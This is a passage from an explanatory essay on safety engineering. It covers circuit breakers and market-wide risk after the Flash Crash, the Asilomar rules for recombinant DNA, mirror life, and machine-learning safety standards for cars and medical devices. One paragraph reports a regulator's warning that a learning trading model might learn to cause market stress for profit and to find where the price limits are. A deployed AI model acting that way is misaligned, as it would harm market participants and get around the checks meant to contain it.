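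Kirilenko and colleagues also favor short pauses, followed by an auction that brings buyers and sellers together at one price. They prefer this to taxes or limits on fast trading, because they expect fast traders to pass those costs on to everyone else. The E-mini's recovery after its pause fits their proposal, but we cannot tell from one recovery what would have happened without the pause.

### When safe firms make an unsafe market

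The usual advice to a firm whose trading program behaves strangely is to switch it off. This protects the firm and follows the principle that a system should fail into a safe state. But if many buyers switch off their programs together in a falling market, the price falls further because fewer buyers remain.

Suppose ten dealers stand ready to buy a stock. The first withdraws when the price has fallen by 1 percent, the second at 2 percent, and so on. If each withdrawal lowers the price by another 1 percent, an initial fall of 1 percent drives out all ten. If each withdrawal lowers the price by only half a percent, the second dealer stays and the fall ends at 1.5 percent. The dealers follow the same rules in both cases. The outcome depends on how far each withdrawal moves the price, which a dealer cannot discover by testing its own program.

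A market with ten dealers can lose any one of them without harm, but all ten could still leave together, because each reacts to the price that the others have moved. Engineers checking this redundancy for common-cause failure could miss the risk, because they would look for a shared supplier, program or power supply, and the dealers might share none of these.

*Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion from 189 interviews with market participants and fieldwork at a trading firm. It combines two older theories. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and affect one another too quickly for people to step in. Other researchers studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run dangerous operations with few accidents,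 and credited habits such as reporting small failures and letting experts make decisions in an emergency. Min and Borch recommend these habits to trading firms. But they find that under some market conditions these habits can make the market less stable, so they also want regulators to deal with the links between firms.

Perrow's theory is hard to test, because a long run without accidents does not refute the claim that one will eventually happen. The narrower point about firms and markets is easier to support, because many participants withdrew on May 6 and the loss of buyers deepened the fall.

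To find such interactions in advance, Cliff and Northrop proposed national simulation centers for financial markets, on the scale of those for weather forecasting. The centers would run many simulated markets to estimate how likely different outcomes are and to look for new ways the system could fail, not to predict prices. One reason for urgency was how much worse the Flash Crash might have been. It ended before the day's trading did, but if the market had closed at the bottom, they argue, investors in Tokyo and then in Europe would have sold too, and a global collapse could have followed. This is plausible, though nobody can check it.

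A simulation of this kind has to imitate programs that firms keep secret and change often. Traders, unlike the weather, may also change their behavior once they know what the simulation shows. Laboratory markets have given useful hints. Baxter and Cartlidge describe a 2012 experiment in which people traded with software. When the software reacted within a tenth of a second, people and programs traded with each other less than they would in a fully mixed market. This separation shrank when researchers slowed the software to human speed. But a bug made some programs trade at prices far from the sensible level, and even in this very simple market, the experimenters noticed it only when they analyzed the results.

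Other proposals borrow from aviation. *Preventing Crashes*, by Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman, suggests that trading firms report errors and near misses without fear of punishment, and that an independent body investigate market accidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for air crashes. The paper also says that a rule requiring some dealers to quote prices continuously makes firms reluctant to stop a program they suspect is faulty. The rule helps keep buyers and sellers in the market, but firms need the freedom to stop to avoid a disaster like Knight's, so a regulator has to decide which matters more at a given moment.

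Regulators now have similar worries about trading programs that learn. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar AI models might all act the same way in a crisis. It also said a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. The first danger resembles May 6, but in the second, creating stress would be part of the program's strategy. Price bands would still limit the damage, since they respond to a price whatever caused it, but a program that could learn to profit from stress might also learn where the bands are.

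### What trading added to safety engineering

The measures all used existing safety principles. A capital limit that blocks orders is an interlock, and so is a price band. A trading halt puts the market into a safe state. But engineers and regulators had to apply these principles to a different system. A firm could follow every one of them internally and still help to cause a crash, so somebody with authority over the whole market had to apply them to the market as well.

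The accident model had to change too, but the new models came from outside trading. Perrow developed his theory from nuclear power and other risky technologies, and Leveson developed hers from accidents involving software. Researchers later used both to explain the Flash Crash. The new methods were mostly automatic versions of old checks, such as price bands for each stock and checking each order against a broker's limits beforehand rather than afterward. None of the four rules provides a reliable way to find dangerous interactions among secret and changing programs, which would be a larger step.

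Knight therefore supports the strong reading, that existing methods are enough if people use them. The Flash Crash mostly counts against it, because no method available in 2010 would have let the fund, the traders or the exchange foresee that their programs were dangerous together. Existing methods could still have limited the harm, since the CME already had an automatic pause that worked, and regulators could have required one for every stock.

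Regulators could manage without such a method partly because trading is unusually easy to stop and undo. Exchanges can halt trading for five minutes without endangering lives, and they can cancel erroneous trades.

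## Rules before any accident: recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, molecular biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms and put this recombinant DNA into living cells that copy it. They worried that if one of those cells turned out to cause disease and escaped from a laboratory, it could multiply and nobody could undo the accident. They wrote safety rules before any such accident had hurt anyone.

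### Cutting and joining genes

DNA carries an organism's hereditary information, and a gene is a stretch of DNA that usually tells a cell how to make one protein. By 1973 biologists could move a gene from one species to another in four steps:

1. They took a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their main chromosome, and cut it open with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA wherever a certain sequence occurs.
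2. They used the same enzyme to cut DNA from another organism, such as a frog.
3. They mixed the pieces. The enzyme left "sticky" ends that paired up even when the pieces came from different species, and a second enzyme sealed the joints.
4. They put the combined ring into a bacterium, which copied the foreign gene every time it divided.

Biologists call the plasmid the vector and the bacterium the host. Some viruses can also be vectors. The usual host was *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which biologists had studied for decades. Many of its strains live in the human gut.

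### A hazard that can grow

When a tank leaks poison, the amount is fixed and the poison thins out as it spreads. A single bacterium that divides once an hour has about 17 million descendants after a day, if nothing stops it. Farmer could judge a reactor accident by how much radioactivity it released, but for a living agent the amount released may be a poor predictor of the eventual harm.

Usually something stops an escaped bacterium, such as competition from natural bacteria that grow faster. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, gave an example in its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976). If a new bacterium makes up 90 percent of a population but grows 10 percent more slowly than its natural rival, it falls to one cell in a million after 207 generations. That takes less than ten days if the bacteria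 divide about once an hour. The example assumes that the foreign gene is a burden, but NIH recognized that some genes could instead help the bacterium, such as a gene for antibiotic resistance or for digesting a nutrient that the natural bacteria cannot use.

NIH knew of no case in which recombinant DNA techniques had created a dangerous organism, so an analyst drawing a fault tree would have had no failure rates to put into it. Decision theorists call this uncertainty rather than risk, because the probabilities are unknown. The experiments that could have supplied the missing facts were often the ones that worried people.

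### From one student's plan to a worldwide pause

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into the bacterium *E. coli*. In June she described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. SV40 could make human cells in a dish look like tumor cells, and *E. coli* lives in people.

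Yi (2025) draws on interviews and letters in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* to reconstruct what followed. Mertz had not seriously considered this danger before, and she told Berg that she would not go on. Berg at first saw no real hazard, but he consulted other scientists and postponed the work. In 1972 Mertz helped discover that DNA cut with the enzyme EcoRI joins together easily, and she used this property to combine SV40 with a plasmid. She then destroyed the result in a steam sterilizer instead of putting it into bacteria.

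Some evidence about SV40 was reassuring. The virus had contaminated early polio vaccine, and when about 100 scientists met in January 1973 at the Asilomar conference center in California, the available records of several million recipients showed no change in cancer rates. But those people had received the natural virus, so their records were of little use in judging the risk from a gut bacterium that carried its genes.

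Ordinary lab precautions were also poor. Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH during most of the controversy, recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that researchers handled viruses on open tables and drew cultures into glass tubes by mouth, protected only by a cotton plug. Many molecular biologists had come from chemistry or physics and had little training with dangerous microbes. After the 1973 meeting, Berg had his staff tested for SV40, and according to Yi, all of them had antibodies. None reported an illness, but the antibodies showed that they had been exposed to the virus despite any precautions they took.

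That June, at a conference in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described how he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics. Two younger scientists asked for a discussion of the dangers, and the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy asked Berg to form a committee.

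The committee answered in July 1974 with Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumor viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The signers, who included Boyer and Cohen, acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile research would suffer. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the moratorium.

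### The vote at Asilomar

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. Fredrickson's account makes the meeting sound disorderly. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on epidemics of gut infections, asked the group that had written the strictest proposal to raise their hands if they had experience with microbes that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little. James Watson, who had signed the moratorium letter, now wanted to end the pause without detailed restrictions. Sydney Brenner of Cambridge asked whether anyone believed the work could be done without any hazard. On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained who might sue whom, which made the scientists more determined to finish with rules of their own.

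The organizers stayed up that night to write a draft, and on the last morning the participants approved it with only four or five hands raised against it. Watson and Cohen were among those opposed. Cohen said he could not support a statement without seeing its wording.

The final *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* is based on two rules. Scientists should build containment into the design of an experiment, and its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The Congressional Research Service (1982) called this risk "perceived hypothetical risk". The organizers conceded that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and they wanted the strictest protection at the beginning. They sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk, and advised against a few altogether, such as copying genes for toxins.

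In June 1976, NIH released detailed guidelines based on these recommendations and made compliance with the guidelines a condition of its funding. NIH (1976) announced that these guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced.

### What the guidelines borrowed

Containment means keeping a dangerous agent from spreading, either by physical barriers or by weakening the agent itself. The physical barriers were old. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, points out that microbiologists had already developed the equipment and facilities for germs known to cause disease. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist, had helped to organize Asilomar. The guidelines set four levels:

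- **P1** is an ordinary laboratory in which people follow standard microbiological practice.
- **P2** adds limits on who may enter during an experiment, and enclosed cabinets for work that throws a lot of fine droplets into the air.
- **P3** is separate from public areas. Air flows into the laboratory from the corridor, and all work with open containers takes place in cabinets.
- **P4** is an isolated building or suite with air locks, showers, and treatment of all air and waste before it leaves.

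These levels roughly followed the ones the federal Center for Disease Control recommended for known germs. Much later, AI companies modeled their own safety levels on a similar scale.

A laboratory can choose the containment level for a known germ from its record of infecting people, but a bacterium that nobody had yet made had no record. NIH's committee therefore judged it by the source of its foreign DNA. Primate DNA seemed the most worrying because its genes might work in people and primate tissue can harbor viruses that infect people. The table gives some of the rules for "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher inserts random fragments of an organism's entire DNA into *E. coli*. The EK levels describe how well the host and vector are disabled.

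| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already trade genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |
| Most plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Most cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Primates | P4, or P3 | EK2 with P4, or EK3 with P3 |

Researchers could lower physical or biological containment by one step if they had purified a DNA fragment to 99 percent and shown that it contained no harmful genes. They could also use lower levels for DNA from primate or cold-blooded vertebrate embryos, which are less likely to carry viruses. The categories were reasonable, but they came from arguments about biology, since no one had counted any infections, and no one knew whether a frog gene was safer than a bird gene.

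### A bacterium that could not live outside

The new part was biological containment, which meant using a host and vector that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would be harmless. Brenner led the discussion of this at Asilomar, and some participants worked late that night to design a safer virus to carry genes. Fredrickson notes that the idea was not completely new. Vaccine makers had long weakened existing germs with known effects before giving them to people, but Brenner wanted to weaken the carrier of genes whose effects nobody knew.

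The lowest level of biological containment, EK1, used an ordinary laboratory strain called K-12. It had come from a patient at Stanford in the 1920s and no longer settled easily in the human gut. EK2 required further genetic changes and laboratory tests to confirm that the changes worked. EK3 also required tests in animals, including humans or other primates. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so researchers doing shotgun experiments with primate DNA needed one of the few P4 laboratories.

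The first approved EK2 host was chi-1776, which Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama built from K-12 and named for the year of American independence. Curtiss disabled it in several ways:

- It could not make diaminopimelic acid, an ingredient of its cell wall that is scarce outside the laboratory. Without it, a growing cell bursts.
- It could not make a slimy coating called colanic acid. Earlier versions had used this coating to survive without a proper wall.
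- It could not make thymine, one of the four "letters" of DNA, and died when none was available.
- It was sensitive to bile salts, which are plentiful in the gut.

Each change was a backup for the other, since a cell that found one missing nutrient would still need the second. The colanic acid episode shows why NIH wanted tests. In theory, lacking the wall ingredient should have been enough to kill the bacteria, but they had another way to survive.

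### Why one barrier was not enough

The guidelines set the EK2 standard at a survival rate of no more than one in 10⁸, or one in 100 million, outside special laboratory conditions. A liter of dense culture can hold about 10¹² bacteria. If someone spilled all of it down a drain, the number that might survive is

10¹² × 1/10⁸ = 10⁴,

or 10,000 living bacteria, any of which might multiply. For a small accident the same standard looks excellent. Singer mentions a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria as the number that might escape in a typical mishap. With 1,000 bacteria, the expected number of survivors is 1,000/10⁸, so there would be at most about one chance in 100,000 that even one survived.

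Physical containment turns large escapes into small ones. If it lets out only one in a million of the bacteria in the liter, a million get out, and the expected number of survivors falls from 10,000 to 0.01. Singer writes that each barrier controls possible failures in the other, so the guidelines always required both.

This is defense in depth. The two barriers work in different ways, so a broken air filter does not restore a bacterium's missing genes. But the calculation omits the possibility that the foreign gene outlives its host. Even K-12 stays alive while it passes through the gut, where it could transfer its plasmid to a tougher bacterium. NIH therefore required plasmids that cannot transfer themselves. Such a plasmid can move only if the host first picks up a second plasmid that can. Singer reports that with suitable plasmids this was usually too rare to detect under conditions meant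 to resemble nature.

The barriers were also less reliable than people thought. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a study for a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, reports that the crippled *E. coli* was less crippled than its makers believed. Grace also explains why a modest improvement in containment may not help much against the worst organisms. Suppose dangerous organisms escape about once a month and new procedures halve that rate. A germ that causes stomach aches would then do half as much harm, but the escape of a germ that can destroy civilization would be delayed by only about a month.

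### The experiment with polyoma virus

Two NIH virologists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, tested the feared event directly. They chose polyoma, a mouse virus that causes tumors in newborn laboratory animals and does not appear to infect people. It infects mice so readily that even a slight infection would show up in their blood. Their team inserted the virus's entire DNA into *E. coli*, using plasmids and a virus that infects bacteria as vectors, and then fed the bacteria to mice or injected them with it.

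The guidelines made this slow to arrange. Experiments with DNA from animal viruses required P4 laboratories unless an EK3 host was available, and none was. The team had to wait for a maximum-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and for approved hosts. Fredrickson later wrote in the preface to his memoir that the containment rules had paradoxically hampered efforts to determine the risks.

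Mice that received live bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not become infected. The team also tested two copies joined end to end, which a mouse cell can recombine to cut out one complete ring of viral DNA. Some injections of this material caused infections, though far less readily than the natural virus. Some of the recombinant DNA also caused tumors when the team injected it into newborn hamsters.

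Most scientists found this reassuring, since putting the virus's DNA into bacteria had made it much less infectious. But the test covered only one virus, in weakened bacteria, and could not show what would happen if bacteria carried a gene for a toxin or a hormone.

Other evidence also suggested that the risk was low. In 1977 scientists at a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut germ. The same year biologists discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so an animal gene inserted at random would seldom work. Curtiss, who had argued for stricter rules in 1974, decided that research with K-12 posed no danger to the public.

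NIH substantially relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and then revised them every few months. By about 1982, little of the original oversight system remained except the work of local committees.

### Was it foresight?

LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on NIH's advisory committee, defends the precautions in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He argues that in 1973 or 1975 scientists had no firm basis for estimating the harm, and that Asilomar and the guidelines set research back by two or three years at most. He also thinks the scientists earned public trust by raising the question before anyone was hurt.

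Critics thought the reaction was expensive and the hazard small. Watson soon regretted signing the letter. The microbiologist Bernard Davis argued that natural selection would work against the new organisms, so they posed no threat to the public. This argument was available before the experiments and proved largely right, although it could not rule out the exceptions that NIH had listed. Grace concludes that Asilomar probably averted no disaster, because the dangers it addressed hardly existed.

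That outcome does not settle whether the precautions were sensible. As Grace points out, someone can believe a disaster is unlikely and still want protection against it. The better criticism is that the precautions lasted too long. By 1979 Singer was complaining that the rules were not loosening fast enough, and Walters attributes the delay to the lack of a clear procedure for changing them. The 1976 guidelines were to be reviewed at least once a year, but they did not specify what evidence would justify a change, so any proposal to relax them could look like an attack on safety.

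Critics also complained that the scientists had asked too narrow a question. The organizers deliberately left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, objected that the scientists considered mainly the experiments they wanted to do and ignored commercial and other uses outside universities. During the conference, Science for the People circulated an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

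Events partly supported the critics. Yi reports that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and that Boyer helped found Genentech in 1976. In the race that followed to copy the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules.

The organizers replied that the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibited making weapons from recombinant DNA. A lawyer for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had assured one of them, David Baltimore, of this in July 1975. The lawyer was right about the law, but the Soviet Union had signed the convention and secretly worked on genetically engineered germs anyway. Laboratory rules could not have stopped that. A wider agenda might have drawn more attention to such work, but might also have kept 150 people from agreeing on anything in three and a half days.

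Susan Wright, another historian, criticized the choice of risk experiments. An article in Grist quotes the transcript of a planning meeting at which one scientist thought using known pathogens would make more scientific sense but be a political mistake. Another called the discussion "molecular politics, not molecular biology". The remarks are good evidence that the planners cared how the results would look, and a test in a more dangerous host might have revealed more. *Science* published the polyoma results in 1979, including the tumors in hamsters, so the article is wrong to claim that disturbing results never reached a major journal.

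### Mirror life and the return to Asilomar

In February 2025, fifty years after the conference, scientists and policy experts met at Asilomar again. One of their subjects was mirror life, which raises a harder version of the question from 1975. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody could make one in 2025, and specialists thought it would take at least another decade.

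In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked toward mirror cells themselves, warned in *Science* against making them. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria both recognize bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape both. The scientists recommended that nobody create one without strong evidence that it would be safe, but they wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue because some could make useful drugs.

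The argument that reassured people about recombinant DNA is much weaker for mirror bacteria. A bacterium with a foreign gene still has all its natural enemies and usually grows more slowly than its rivals. A mirror bacterium might also grow slowly, because much of its food would have the wrong handedness, but it could still spread if almost nothing killed it. Scientists could try to cripple it as Curtiss crippled chi-1776, but once they published how to build the crippled version, someone else could build one without the defects.

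Skeptics answer that the danger is hypothetical and that a ban could slow useful chemistry, much as critics argued in 1975. But waiting would disrupt less research than it did in 1974, when researchers had to stop experiments they were ready to do, because very few now have plans that depend on a complete mirror cell. If the warning is right, though, researchers could not safely run an experiment like Rowe and Martin's, since the test organism would itself be the hazard.

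### How new the rules were

Researchers working with recombinant DNA did not know what their experiments could do if something went wrong, whereas most of the older methods assume that engineers know this about their systems. The new accident model came from the study of infectious disease, in which a small release can grow. Physical containment already existed, but many molecular biologists were not using it properly. To that extent the case resembles the Therac-25, whose makers left out known protections.

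Biological containment was a new method, with a numerical standard and an approval procedure. It applied the old principle of inherently safe design by making the organism itself less able to do harm. Grading experiments by guessing how hazardous they were was also new, since the older grades relied on records of disease.

The recombinant DNA case supports the weak reading, that the general principles still hold. The best candidate for a new principle is the rule that people who know almost nothing should begin with strict containment and loosen it only as evidence comes in. Safety reserves also protect against ignorance, but an engineer who leaves a reserve normally has some estimate of the load. Doctors, however, followed much the same rule long before 1975 when they quarantined patients with unfamiliar diseases. The novelty was its use on organisms that did not yet exist.

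The recombinant DNA case provides less evidence about the strong reading, that existing methods are enough. The methods scientists invented for recombinant DNA were never tested against the danger they were meant to prevent. The result would probably have been the same with good physical containment alone, and might have been the same with no special protection at all.

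## Machine learning in cars and medical devices: harm without a fault or a full specification

Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, engineers who use machine learning can test the finished product as often as they like, but they have no complete statement of what it should do.

To build a pedestrian detector with machine learning, engineers collect images, mark the pedestrians in them, and run a program that adjusts the numbers in a model until its answers match the marks. The model may contain millions of these numbers, but no line of code states what a pedestrian is. Engineers can build a tumor detector from medical scans in the same way.

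Safety engineers usually check a system against its specification, a statement of what it must and must not do. In machine learning, the training examples take the specification's place. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that a set of examples is always incomplete, and that the most dangerous situations are often rare. They also doubt that anyone could fully specify how to recognize a pedestrian. Engineers can write parts of such a specification, such as a requirement that a pedestrian be less than 9 feet tall. That would rule out some false detections, but it wouldn't stop the system from mistaking a mailbox for a pedestrian.

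A learned model can therefore cause harm when nothing is broken. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 may be running just as it did when it passed its tests. The Therac-25's programmer made mistakes that somebody could find in the code and correct, whereas a detector may miss a pedestrian through no particular mistake, because nobody collected that kind of example.

### What the car standard left out

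The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published ISO 26262, its safety standard for electronics and software in cars, in 2011. Engineers who follow it list the hazardous events a system could cause and rate each one by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. The rating determines how rigorously they must work, much as the safety class does for medical software under IEC 62304.

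ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by "malfunctioning behaviour". According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), this means a departure from the design intent, so the standard does not cover whether the intended behavior is safe. That limited scope made sense for brakes, because engineers knew what a brake should do and the driver watched the road. When software replaces the driver in monitoring the road, it can misinterpret what is in front of the car even if every part works.

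Many of the standard's techniques also assume that a person wrote the code. Salay and colleagues checked which of the standard's 34 techniques for individual units of software suit a learned model. Testing values at the edge of the allowed range works unchanged. Walking through the code needs adapting, because people cannot read a neural network as they read a program. A rule against using the same variable name twice has no meaning for a neural network. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO broaden its definition of a hazard and relax its demand for a complete specification where software has to recognize things.

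### A woman crossing the road in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had made of her in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*:

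| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
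| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it had no record that she was moving steadily across the road. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

The car was about 110 meters away when its radar first detected her. Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 meters per second squared, which stops a car traveling at 45 miles per hour in about 29 meters once the brakes are fully on. When the software identified the danger, the car was about 22 meters from her and needed about 26 meters to stop. The software then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do to avoid violent braking for false alarms. After that second, it still did not brake hard, because Uber had programmed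 it to brake hard only when that could prevent the collision altogether.

The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car. An engineer looking for malfunctions under ISO 26262 could have approved every component.

### The same crossing under two newer standards

ISO wrote ISO 21448 to cover "safety of the intended functionality", publishing a first version in 2019 and the full standard in 2022. Both came after the crash, so applying the standard to Tempe is an exercise in hindsight. The analysis would go roughly as follows:

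1. Engineers describe the function and its limits. The car drives itself on mapped city roads at up to 45 miles per hour, by day and by night.
2. They identify the hazard, which is that the car keeps its speed while a person moves into its path. ISO (2022) took the definition of a hazard from ISO 26262 and replaced the word "malfunctioning" with "hazardous", so no fault is necessary.
3. They look for weaknesses and for conditions that could trigger them. The failure to allow for jaywalkers is a gap in the specification, and the changing labels are a limit in performance. A person pushing a bicycle across the road triggers both.
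4. They improve the function or restrict its use. After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. It also limited its road tests to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour.
5. They test the situations they know about, then search for ones they don't, through long road tests and simulation. They compare the remaining risk with a limit they set beforehand, such as one accident in a certain number of miles.
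6. They keep monitoring the cars after release.

When Uber replayed the sensor data through its revised software, the software recognized the woman 88 meters away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is good evidence that Uber fixed the problem it already knew about. The fifth step is harder, because engineers have to decide when they have searched long enough for situations nobody has imagined.

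UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, followed in April 2020. Under it, the developer of a vehicle that drives without human supervision writes a safety case. The standard lists many things to consider, including bad sensor data and biased training data. The developer can exclude a condition from those in which the car will operate, but must then argue that the exclusion does not itself create an unacceptable risk. In an example from UL (2023), a developer excludes snow but still has to plan for snow that nobody forecast. The developer argues that the car can safely stop in its lane and that such stops will be rare enough.

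A developer would have had trouble making the same argument for excluding jaywalkers. Restricting a car to mapped roads does not stop people from crossing them. In Tempe the median had a brick pattern that looked like a path, although there were signs against crossing. The city later counted 66 pedestrians in one day along about 500 feet of the road, which had no sidewalk. A nearby event probably raised the count, but pedestrians were clearly not a freak occurrence there.

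UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which Edge Case Research (2020) describes as a way to check in the field whether the assumptions in the safety case are true. A developer could count how often the software reclassifies an object it is tracking. If this happened much more often than the safety case assumed, the developer would have a warning before anyone was hurt.

The standard leaves a lot to the developer. It sets no pass mark and no acceptable level of risk (Underwriters Laboratories, 2020). An independent assessor must audit the safety case, but that assessor can come from inside the company, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a principal contributor to the standard. UL 4600 also excludes road tests to the extent that their safety depends on a human supervisor, so it would not have fully covered Uber's test.

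Uber could have prevented the death without either standard. It had switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking because its own radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. It solved both problems after the crash. It had also cut the crew from two operators to one, and rarely checked what the remaining operator did. She was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and that Uber's safety culture was inadequate. Like AECL with the Therac-25, Uber had removed old protections before it knew how well the new software worked.

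### What 275 million miles can show

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety by driving alone. Americans were dying in traffic at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the formula for failure-free tests, showing with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier would take

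−ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

That distance seemed out of reach then, but Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has probably covered it since. Its cars had driven more than 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). By the end of June 2026 the total was over 270 million and growing by roughly 50 million miles a quarter, so it probably passed 275 million in July.

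Waymo reports that over those 270 million miles its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The 82 percent reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 for Waymo and over 1,000 for human drivers, a difference too large to be due to chance. Crashes involving pedestrians, like the one in Tempe, were down by 93 percent.

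The record is weaker evidence about deaths, because they are much rarer. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles, so even one or two among Waymo's crashes would leave the comparison uncertain. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries, which makes the sample larger but does not answer Kalra and Paddock's question. Their calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, but Waymo changed its software and vehicles over those years. Still, there is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars rarely injure anyone, and such cars seem likely to kill fewer people too.

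The cars drove these miles only after the decision to put them on the road, so regulators need other evidence to judge a newcomer. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as built around a safety case. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, keep monitoring their cars in service, and show that the cars drive at least as safely as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

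### Approving a medical device that will change

Medical regulators faced a different problem because the FDA reviews a particular version of a device, while a developer can retrain a model whenever new data arrive. A manufacturer normally has to apply again if it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This suits a pump that changes every few years, and the software recalls of the 1990s had given the FDA good reason to be cautious about changes.

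Salay and colleagues note that retraining a model on slightly different data can rearrange its internal structure, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment. The FDA therefore typically authorized "locked" models, which do not change in use. But a locked model can become less accurate when a hospital buys new scanners or sees different patients, and any correction has to wait for another review.

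In a discussion paper published in April 2019, the FDA proposed agreeing with manufacturers in advance on some future changes to machine learning software. It gave the hypothetical example of software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies. If the retrained model did this in the agreed tests, the manufacturer could release it without a new review. If the model could also predict instability 15 minutes ahead and the manufacturer wanted to advertise this, it would have to apply again, because the plan did not include that use.

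The FDA calls such an agreement a predetermined change control plan. Under its final guidance for AI devices, issued in December 2024, the plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the results the new version must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

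In February 2020 the FDA authorized Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, along with a plan for modifying it later. Congress did not give the agency explicit authority to approve such plans until December 2022. The FDA has since authorized them for other AI devices.

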